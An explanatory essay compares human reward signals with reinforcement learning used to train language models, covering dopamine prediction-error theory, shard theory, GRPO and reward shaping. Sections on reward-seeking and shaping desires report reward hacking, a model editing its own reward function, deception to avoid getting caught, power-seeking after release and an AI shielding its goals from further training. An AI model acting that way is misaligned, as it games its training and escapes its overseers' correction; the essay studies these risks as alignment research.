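# How human reward signals differ from the reinforcement signals used to train AI

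## What is a reward signal in a brain, and what is one in AI training?

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a machine learns from the consequences of what it does. It acts, then receives a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever it was doing or thinking at the time. That signal is the reward, and a punishment is a negative reward. People receive such signals from birth, in the form of food, pain, warmth and company. Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, to predict text, and only later adjust them with rewards.

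Psychologists and engineers both talk about "reward" because their fields have a common history. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces that history from Edward Thorndike, whose puzzle-solving cats tended to repeat whatever had led to a pleasant result, to the algorithms that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built on later animal research in the 1980s. In the 1990s neuroscientists found the central quantity of those algorithms in the firing of monkeys' neurons. Despite this history, the meaning of "reward" differs between the two fields in several respects.

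### Reward in the brain

A reward function is the rule, in brain circuits or in code, that determines when a reward arrives and how large it is. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two subsystems*, part 3 of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* series, he divides the brain into two parts. One part, which makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and striatum, produces useless output at first and improves by learning within a lifetime. The other part is largely built in by the genome and, among other jobs, sends rewards to the part that learns. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status using broadly similar learning machinery but different innate rewards.

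The innate circuits can respond to a sweet taste, a face or a scream, but they have no access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. Evolution also could not simply have rewarded survival or reproduction, according to an essay in Asterisk on Byrnes's theory, because an animal would be dead or childless by the time it learned from that signal. Food, play and exploration therefore bring their own rewards, long before they help the animal survive or reproduce. The essay acknowledges that the theory is far from validated in its details, but cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the genome's specific instructions are concentrated there.

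A learner learns little from a reward it already expected. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although it preceded the outcome just as reliably. This result is usually interpreted to mean that learning is driven by prediction error, the difference between the reward the learner predicted and what happened. Prediction errors require predictions, and the learner's running prediction of the reward still to come is its value estimate, which the technical literature calls a value function or a critic.

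The standard formula, as Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, give it, is δ = r + γV(next) − V(current). In words:

error = reward now + discounted estimate for the next moment − estimate for the current moment

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, published in The Transmitter, gives the example of a child learning what the sound of an ice cream truck means. In this version, with invented numbers, the ice cream is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and after each error the child's estimate moves by half the error. Each afternoon has three steps: the truck's tune starts on a quiet street, the child reaches the queue, and the child gets the ice cream. The tune comes without warning, so the estimate for the quiet street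 stays at zero.

On the first day the child expects nothing, so the only error comes with the cone: 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The estimate for standing in the queue rises to 5. On the second day, reaching the queue produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 before any ice cream appears, and the estimate for the tune rises to 2.25. The error at the cone falls to 5.

| | Error at the tune | Error at the queue | Error at the cone |
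|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Day 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Day 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| After many days | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the truck has sold out one day, the error at the last step is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The table also shows one way to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which earlier acts or thoughts deserve the credit or blame for a reward. Each moment is used only to correct the prediction made at the moment before it, so the learner doesn't have to remember the whole afternoon. Over repeated days, the credit moves back to the tune.

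Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like the table. In the landmark 1997 experiments by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, which Dudhabhate and Costa review, between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. The same neurons did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later work showed that the signal does something. Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons in a version of Kamin's experiment, and the rats then learned about the second cue after all. So dopamine, on this theory, carries the error and not the reward itself. (Many dopamine neurons follow other patterns, and the match is closest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens.)

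### Reward in the training of a language model

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses no reward in this sense. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, as do the personas, or characters, it can play. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers, still by imitation.

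Reinforcement learning is used when there is no answer to copy, only a way of scoring attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model samples responses to a prompt, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and the optimizer makes higher-scoring responses more probable. The scores can come from several sources.

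One source of reward signals in AI training is human preference. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use it to score far more answers than people could read. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

For mathematics and programming, a short program can score an attempt. It returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a single score for the finished attempt.

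Many tasks have no answer key, and human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers also have another language model grade answers against written principles or a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. Anthropic published an early version of this method in 2022 and called its list of principles a constitution. The grader can also score each step of an attempt, and this kind of score is called a process reward. Clay and colleagues built a process reward for a single competition problem, with partial credit for each of five intermediate results.

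All of these methods are in use in 2026, often on the same model. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo 3 on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference rewards and rewards from automatic checkers as parts of one field. The largest companies disclose less about how they combine these methods. The common picture of AI training, in which a model gets one score at the end of a long task, therefore describes an important part of training but omits the dense training signal in pretraining and the graded scores from reward models and rubrics.

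That part deserves a worked example, since the contrast with the ice cream truck is sharpest there. A widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. ("Policy" is the technical term for the learner's way of choosing actions, here the model's choice of tokens.) The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm judges each attempt against the others. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests:

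- The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.
- Each success gets the weight (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failure gets the weight (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The optimizer then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, in proportion to these weights. Every token within an attempt gets the same weight. If a successful 3,000-token attempt includes a wrong turn that the model later corrected, the tokens in the wrong turn get +1.73, just like those in the correction. Their average weights differ only over many prompts, because wrong turns occur more often in failed attempts.

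The group's mean partly serves the same function as the value estimate in a brain. It represents the expected reward, and the algorithm reinforces an answer only to the extent that its reward exceeds the mean. Rarer successes therefore count for more. If only one attempt in eight passed, its weight would be +2.65. But the algorithm computes a single mean for the whole prompt, after the attempts are over. It has no forecast for the middle of an attempt comparable to the brain's estimate for standing in the queue, so it cannot assign credit backward step by step. Clay and colleagues note that, formally, the entire answer behaves like one choice with one reward. This is an engineering choice. Older algorithms for language models, such as proximal policy optimization, train a critic that makes a forecast at every token.

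If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Clay and colleagues show this in a toy task that rewarded only one particular film quotation. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably after a long period without improvement, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned to. The usual training objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the reward mostly redistributes probability among things the model could already do.

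### Does the brain do reinforcement learning at all?

We can check whether a language model was trained with reinforcement learning by reading its training code. Whether brains do reinforcement learning is an open question, and part of the disagreement is about what the term means. Brains clearly do it in Thorndike's broad sense, in which consequences change what an animal does. Many researchers doubt that brains do it in the narrow sense of running an algorithm that predicts and maximizes a sum of future rewards. SensorimotorAI (2026) reported on a debate among six researchers at Berkeley's Redwood Center and found that nearly all of them thought standard reinforcement learning explains 10 to 20 percent of biological behavior. Adam Lowet, who had argued for reinforcement learning, agreed. These estimates are guesses, though the researchers made them after weeks of debate.

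Eli Sennesh asked the other participants in the series to "abolish the value function". According to SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 1* (2025), Sennesh objects to treating reward as something the environment supplies, because its worth depends on the animal's internal state. Sennesh also proposes that animals try to stay close to a best path, as a thermostat stays close to a set temperature, rather than accumulate reward. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2021) describes the brain as anticipating the body's needs and trying to meet them before they arise.

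The complaint is right that an animal's environment does not deliver its reward, and Byrnes's picture already allows for this, because its reward function is made of brain circuits. In songbirds, for example, the reward comes from inside the bird. According to Asterisk, a young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note it sings matches its memory of a tutor's song, and the same circuits suppress the error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The claim that animals hold a course instead of maximizing reward is more substantial, because it concerns the purpose of reward. Sennesh does allow for a critic, as long as it estimates something physical, such as the energy a foraging animal gains per unit of time.

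A separate dispute concerns dopamine. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back from an outcome to its cause. For example, someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant first searches memory for a cause, then forms a prediction about the restaurant. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one of their eleven tests, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response grew, whereas the prediction-error theory implies that it should start high and shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place.

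Qian and colleagues replied with a different experiment. Their mice learned that an odor led to water three times in four. One group then also received extra water at unannounced moments, and both their licking and their dopamine response to the odor fell. A second group received the same extra water, but always after a different odor. Their licking at the first odor held steady, and their dopamine response to it dropped less. The backward-looking theory predicts no difference between the groups, because the first odor was an equally good candidate cause of the water in both. The formula predicts a difference, because unannounced water raises the estimate of future reward during the wait between trials, so the odor marks a smaller increase.

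The dispute continues. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice may treat the two odors as alike because both come before water, and that this protects the first one. The essay with the ice cream truck, in The Transmitter, argues that defenders of the formula can fit almost any result because they can choose which moments get an estimate. Qian and colleagues did need to give the waiting time an estimate for their explanation to work. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a researcher on the other side of the debate describes a test that depends less on such choices. Mice in virtual reality were teleported toward or away from a reward, and their dopamine jumped or dipped with the sudden change in prospects, as the formula requires.

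Researchers in the backward-looking camp have since reported a result that the standard theory did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sugar water once a minute for some mice and once every ten minutes for others. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn and the second about 9, so both took about the same total time.

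Anne Collins questions whether people learn values gradually in simple reward tasks, a view summarized in SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 5* (2025). People may instead remember what worked a moment ago and repeat it until it becomes a habit that no longer depends on whether the outcome was good. *RL or not RL?* reanalyzed seven data sets and found that this combination of short-term memory and habit explains people's choices best, without any gradual learning of values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also conclude, from a large data set, that models need richer memories of the past than a single running forecast of reward. These short laboratory tasks tell us less about how years of hunger or praise shape a person.

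Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will soon either improve the classical theory significantly or abandon it. Either way, human reward signals can still be compared with those in AI training, though some arguments would no longer hold. Jeong and colleagues' theory still begins from events that are innately meaningful to the animal, and in Collins's account good outcomes still determine which actions get repeated in the first place. These researchers therefore all accept that innate rewards exist, but they disagree about the formula, so any argument about human values that depends on its details is also in doubt.

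### Learned values, and which differences matter

The term "value estimate" is misleading, because it refers to a forecast of reward and not to something the learner has come to care about. A learned value is the latter, and it shows in what the learner pursues across many situations, including ones where no reward follows. A child whose parents praised sharing has learned to value it if the child also shares when nobody is watching. Byrnes makes a related distinction between innate drives and explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which no circuit in the brainstem could represent. The same rewards can be consistent with more than one learned value. A model rewarded for passing tests may have come to pursue working software or only passing tests, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as the tests are good.

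A difference between human and AI rewards matters if changing it alone would change what the learner ends up caring about, and is superficial if changing it would affect only the speed of learning or the resources it uses. The size of the reward is superficial in GRPO. If each success earns 10 instead of 1, the mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, but the weights are still +1.73 and −0.58. Sampling 64 attempts per prompt instead of 8 is also superficial, since it makes the averages less noisy and uses more computing. Replacing the test suite with a person's impression of the code matters, because code that merely looks right would then be rewarded too.

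A difference in learning speed can be hard to separate from a difference in outcome. The smaller model in the quotation task failed to learn at all, rather than learning slowly. A learner that picks up one habit early may also spend its time in situations that strengthen the habit further. For a fair comparison, researchers should wait until both learners' behavior is stable before assessing what they care about. Engineers can come close to this by training the same model twice with one thing changed. Nobody can rerun a childhood with one kind of reward removed, so the evidence about people has to come from animals, unusual lives and theory.

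## How does a reward turn into something the learner cares about?

Developers who reward a model for passing tests hope that it will come to pursue working software. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a reward updates the learner, and that the learner need not want the thing that updates it. Textbooks describe the learner's job as maximizing reward, which suggests that a well-trained learner will want reward itself, a view Turner once held.

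### Reward as an update

In Turner's main example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work, and the first bite produces a reward in the brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite: that it would be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, that a hungry person holding a slice should eat it. None of these thoughts is about reward. The person becomes more likely to go for pizza in similar situations, but hasn't started to want activity in a reward circuit. If the person had instead sat down thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough such meals they might care about reward for its own sake.

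The same point is easier to see in training code. In the simplest algorithms, each update to a language model follows this rule:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the sampled tokens more probable

The reward is only a multiplier on the weight update, setting how far the weights move and whether the sampled tokens become more or less probable. The model never receives the reward as an input. In the earlier programming example, the update made the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable, whether those tokens came from careful debugging or from a guess about what the tests check. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action, but withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

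Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, and the robot later works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button. It acts on impulses to pick up trash, and it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead. This argument fails if the robot presses the button by accident before it can foresee the effect. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee this, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

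Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the behavior that earns the most reward, but only if the algorithm covers every situation, however remote or dangerous. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate for every possible situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to its neighbors. With a discount of 0.9, a drug worth 100 that is ten steps away is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, where the learner is now. That is more than a meal worth 10 next door, so the learner heads for the drug. A real learner that tried everything once would soon die, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

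### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope extended the idea into a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Berkeley center CHAI, describes values as influences that rewards build up and particular contexts activate, affecting a person's decisions. Pope and Turner call each influence a shard. For instance, a friend's smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Repeated often enough, this produces a lasting influence in favor of friendship.

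They illustrate the theory with a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby's genome supplies a simple circuit that responds to sugar. When the baby grabs at a pouch within reach and happens to get some juice, the circuit delivers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the grabbing. At this stage, the behavior is little more than a reflex.

Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict the world and forms a concept of a juice pouch as something that still exists when out of sight. The baby can now turn or crawl toward a pouch, and when that leads to sugar, the reward strengthens the searching too. Later, the baby can work out where juice is likely to be and imagine the results of different actions. The old impulse then favors plans that the baby expects to end in juice, because similar thoughts have led to sugar before. By this point the baby pursues juice in many situations, so juice has become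 a learned value.

By then, other rewards have built other shards, and the shards compete. The juice shard makes the learner more likely to take a friend's juice, and the friendship shard makes it less likely. Lampreys choose between behaviors in a somewhat similar way. Separate regions of the fish's brain promote feeding, fleeing and mating, and the striatum lets the strongest signal through to the muscles.

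The theory explains why someone would value juice or a friend rather than the reward that either brings. It explains less well how people acquire goals by imitation or instruction, before pursuing them has brought any reward. It also depends on the disputed claim that the brain does some form of reinforcement learning. Turner concedes that people care somewhat about how experiences feel, and guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This example doesn't fit a theory in which people simply want pizza, though pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

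### Why a model might pursue reward after all

Training selects for whatever earns reward. Engineers keep improving this process, and they judge a new algorithm largely by how much reward its models earn. A capable model might therefore end up pursuing reward, since a model with that aim would do well under this selection. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that make it their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

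That reply works as long as reward and the intended goal coincide. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that the intended goal is at a disadvantage when the two differ. They propose that a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten tests, one of them mistaken, and that the reward model gives 5 points for a confident summary but 4 for one that admits doubts.

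| What the model pursues | Tests passed | Summary score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software, honestly described | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Passing tests, honestly described | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Passing tests and pleasing the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward itself | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A long-term goal that requires being released | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The motivation the developers wanted receives the least reward. The bottom three motivations produce the same behavior in training, so the reward cannot distinguish them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) explains why the differences still matter. A capable model that wants reward would look for new ways to get it when they became available, possibly by manipulating people. One with a long-term goal would seek power after its release. A model with a patchwork of narrow motives that suit its training tasks is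 unlikely to try anything so new. Developers could partly tell these models apart by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful. A model that wants reward would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train the tendency away, whereas a model that wants to be released has a reason to refuse.

Varied training favors more general motives. A patchwork of narrow motives includes none suited to a new kind of task, but a motive to do whatever earns reward still applies, so each new task gives that motive more influence. Language models learn general patterns of text, rather than memorizing passages, for much the same reason. But Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough.

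Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to continue until only the motivations that get the most reward are left. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain kinds of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. A model that is caught using a hack a few times early in training may avoid it from then on, even though a subtler version would have got more reward. If history matters this much in general, they say, the model they propose won't be much help in predicting motivations.

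Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022. One of Turner's original arguments was that a learner has no thoughts about reward early in training, so there are none to strengthen. In a later post on the website TurnTrout, Turner withdraws this argument in the case of language models. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are available to be strengthened from the start. I find no counterpart to this in childhood, since people come to value their friends and interests long before they hear of a reward system in the brain.

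Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task for no reward. The prediction would be wrong if a model made that choice more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal. Hard-coding the answers to tests doesn't count against the prediction, because it is an unintended way of doing the task. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. What a model writes about its reasons is weak evidence either way. "To get higher reward, I should do X" could express a desire for reward, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of AIs in the training text.

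### When the value estimate overrules the reward

According to a 2023 note on Turner's essay, the essay's argument applies only to algorithms that strengthen actions directly. People also plan by imagining outcomes and choosing among them. A planner that rated those outcomes with the reward function would be pursuing reward in the ordinary sense. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the planner instead uses a value estimate, which can differ from the reward function's output.

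In *Reward function design: a starter pack* (2025), he gives the example of a person who avoids a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. The reward function would give a large reward for the drug, but the person's value estimate for taking it is negative, so they stay away. The rule from the ice cream example shows why this can last. Suppose the estimate for taking the drug is −5, the reward would be +10, and each update moves the estimate by half the error. As long as the person abstains, there is no reward and no error, so the estimate stays at −5. A single dose would produce an error of 10 − (−5) = 15 and raise the estimate to +2.5, so the person would want the drug the next time.

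The estimate of −5 is badly wrong as a forecast of reward. It still determines the choice because the brain uses it before acting, while the reward function responds only afterward. Some people even change their reward function to agree with their estimate. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. This makes sense to the person, but to an engineer who had written the reward function, it would look as if the learner had escaped its training.

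A language model trained with GRPO has no separate value estimate that could override a reward. It can still avoid a reward by never producing the answer that would earn it, much as a person can avoid a drug for life. But the model has much less control over what it encounters, because developers choose its prompts and sample many answers to each. If it tries some trick once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts at each of 100 suitable prompts will include about six instances of the trick for the reward to strengthen.

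### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes generalizes from such cases in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), separating learning about the world from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire. The second process keeps bringing desires closer to the reward function. If the reward function contains errors, the desires eventually reflect them.

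Errors in reward functions are hard to avoid. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common one in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where a reward function mixes people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, parents who want a child to play the piano well might reward hours of practice. A child whose desires matched that reward exactly would want to spend hours at the piano whether or not they improved. Byrnes worries about more extreme cases, such as an AI that gets reward from human feedback and threatens people's families to obtain it.

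It may not help to stop shaping a learner's desires at some point while it keeps learning about the world. Early stopping, a standard machine learning technique of this kind, works when a model picks up the true pattern before the noise, and Byrnes doubts that desires form in that order. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a learner to acquire the second desire first, because getting caught has an immediate and visible result, so stopping early would preserve the wrong one.

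Stopping early also makes the outcome depend on which desires happened to form first. Byrnes considers this minor compared with the problem of applying vague concepts in new circumstances. An AI that had learned to want "human flourishing" might face a choice, created by some new technology, that fits the phrase in some ways and not in others. A person in that position can keep thinking about the case and notice how it feels, which draws on innate rewards again. An AI without human-like social instincts has no equivalent reactions to draw on. One commenter on the essay disagreed, pointing out that Claude models already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from human text and later training. Byrnes replied that science fiction has already covered most of the strange cases people think to ask about, so these are a poor test of truly new ones.

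Learners may also decide when their shaping should stop. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who wants cigarettes. Someone halfway through a disarmament campaign would likewise refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. An AI with long-term goals would have the same reason to protect them, which is welcome if its goals are good by then but dangerous otherwise. Byrnes thinks it is better to block some updates and allow others, as he believes human social instincts do, but he has no finished proposal.

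### How much do genes decide?

Shard theory divides the brain much as Byrnes does, but assumes that the innate reward circuits are fairly simple. The genome cannot attach fear directly to the concept of death, for example, because that concept forms in different neurons in different people. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate.

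Miller's evidence comes largely from twin studies. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences, and Miller puts it at about 40 percent for political values. For many traits it rises with age, as with intelligence, where estimates go from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few circuits before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall with age. Growing up in the same home usually has little effect on how alike people turn out.

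Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50 percent heritability for a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory concerns how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. Byrnes proposed that genes give people different reward functions, and that over the years people find the ideas and ways of living that suit theirs. A child with an innate leaning toward authoritarian ideas may never encounter them in a sheltered home, but will probably encounter them as an adult, so heritability rises with age. Innate rewards themselves also change, most obviously at puberty. Genes for taste can contribute to a liking for one brand of chocolate, even though no one has a separate gene for each thing they like.

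This answers the objection about age, but not Miller's broader complaint. Miller argues that researchers who start from what a genome could encode tend not to ask what problem a drive evolved to solve, and so may underestimate how many specialized rewards there are. The twin studies are also evidence against any account in which parents' praise explains most of the differences between people's values. Differences in what children find rewarding seem to matter more. But these studies mostly compare ordinary homes, so they can't show how a child would turn out with no praise at all.

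### From differences in reward to differences in values

A difference between human and AI rewards can affect the learner's values by changing which acts and thoughts the reward strengthens. Innate differences between children change what a reward strengthens, and so does a faulty test in a coding task. Timing can too, because a smile strengthens whatever someone was thinking just before it, while a single score at the end applies to the whole answer.

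Shaping also usually lasts longer in people than in language models. A person's desires keep changing for life, within limits the person partly chooses. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it carries the desires it had then into situations its training never included.

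## Does it matter how often the reward arrives?

A toddler learning to walk gets feedback from every wobble and bump, while a coding agent may work for hours before its tests return a single number. To find out whether this difference affects what a learner comes to care about, a researcher would have to change how often the reward arrives without changing what it rewards. Many ways of making rewards more frequent also change what is rewarded.

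### How much can one score teach?

Information theory gives one measure of the gap. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, finding out whether it passed provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This comes to 1 bit when the model passes half the time, and less at any other rate because the result is easier to guess. With two successes in eight attempts, as in the earlier programming example, it is 0.81 bits per attempt. With one success in a thousand, it is about 0.011 bits, because nearly every attempt fails, as expected. Pretraining, by contrast, shows the model the right answer every time. If the model gave that answer a probability of one in a thousand, seeing it provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, almost 900 times as much.

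In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord adds the length of the attempt to this calculation. A token of text provides at most about 16 bits early in pretraining and, by Ord's estimate, about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, the model must write a whole attempt to get one bit. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on a hard competition problem, so it got less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that agents use a million tokens on tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, which gives a millionth of a bit per token.

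Ord notes that these figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A test result bears directly on what the developers want the model to do, so even a few bits of this kind can be very useful.

They do in practice. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, starting from a version that solved 49.4 percent of a standard benchmark. Ten updates, each based on 512 attempts, raised this to 56.2 percent. Each score was a count of passed checks with at most about 36 possible values, so all the scores together carried no more than about 26,000 bits. Some 550 words of plain text take up as much space in a computer file. (This leaves out what the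 model's critic had learned from earlier attempts.)

So few bits are enough because the model could already do most of what the tasks required. Picking out one of 1,000 procedures that a model already knows takes only about 10 bits, while learning a language from scratch takes far more. The same should apply to motives. A few thousand pass-or-fail scores could easily select one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining, though they could hardly specify a new set of values.

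Ord guesses that the shortage of information makes models narrower, so that reinforcement learning produces great skill on the tasks it covers but little improvement elsewhere. That would matter for values, which by definition show up across many situations. But the narrowness could also come from how the tasks are chosen. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, while developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with particular skills in mind. If that is the cause, scoring the same tasks more often wouldn't fix it.

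### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Developers who want more feedback can reward progress along the way, though this can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer first gives every situation a number, its potential, which might represent how close the learner is to finishing. Each step then earns

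extra reward = γ × potential of the next situation − potential of this one

where γ is the same discount as before, and the potential is zero once the task is over. Consider a child learning to tie a shoelace, with invented potentials and γ = 0.9. The last column discounts each extra reward back to the start.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
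| Tie the first knot | 2 | 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1.60 |
| Make a loop | 4 | 6 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 1.26 |
| Wrap the other lace around it | 6 | 8 | 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 | 0.97 |
| Pull it through and finish | 8 | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −5.83 |
| Total | | | | −2.00 |

The total is exactly minus the potential at the start. Every potential in between cancels out, because it is added when the child reaches a situation and subtracted when the child leaves it, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. A child who gives up after the first knot gets 1.6 and then 0.9 × (0 − 4) = −3.6, which again adds up to −2. Since every route from the same start changes by the same amount, the best route stays the best. If a finished bow itself earns 10, the child still gains 2 on the last step.

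The formula is also the prediction error from the ice cream example without the reward term. If the potential is the learner's own value estimate, the real reward plus the extra reward equals the prediction error. So on the standard theory of dopamine, the burst at the truck's tune helps the brain spread credit for the ice cream and doesn't give the child an additional reason to want the tune. A brain that computes an error at every moment could have the same goal as a learner that gets one reward at the end.

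Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward of any other form may change which behavior is best, unless we assume something more about the task. Ordinary praise is one such reward, because parents don't take it back. Suppose a parent gives 2 for every loop and the child loses nothing by undoing one. Making and undoing loops forever is then worth 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 and so on, or about 10.5. Making one loop and then finishing the bow is worth 2 + 0.81 × 10, or 10.1, so a child who cared only about these rewards would never finish.

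Even with extra rewards of the safe form, the theorem guarantees less than developers need. It covers only the best behavior, which a learner may not reach unless it trains long enough and tries enough things. Real training stops well before that, and two learners whose rewards make the same behavior best may have picked up different habits by then. The theorem also doesn't establish a learner's motives, since different motives can produce the same best behavior.

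With GRPO, the extra rewards have to be assigned to the individual steps they were given for, or they have no effect. If a developer added them up for each attempt instead, all eight attempts at a prompt would shift by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean would cancel the shift.

### What happens when developers try it

Rewards along the way can determine whether a model learns something at all. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 4 percent of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10 percent, while the partial credit described earlier raised it to 92 percent. Some of the model's solutions also took a different approach from the researchers' worked solution. But the researchers could build an accurate grader only because they were studying one problem whose answer they knew.

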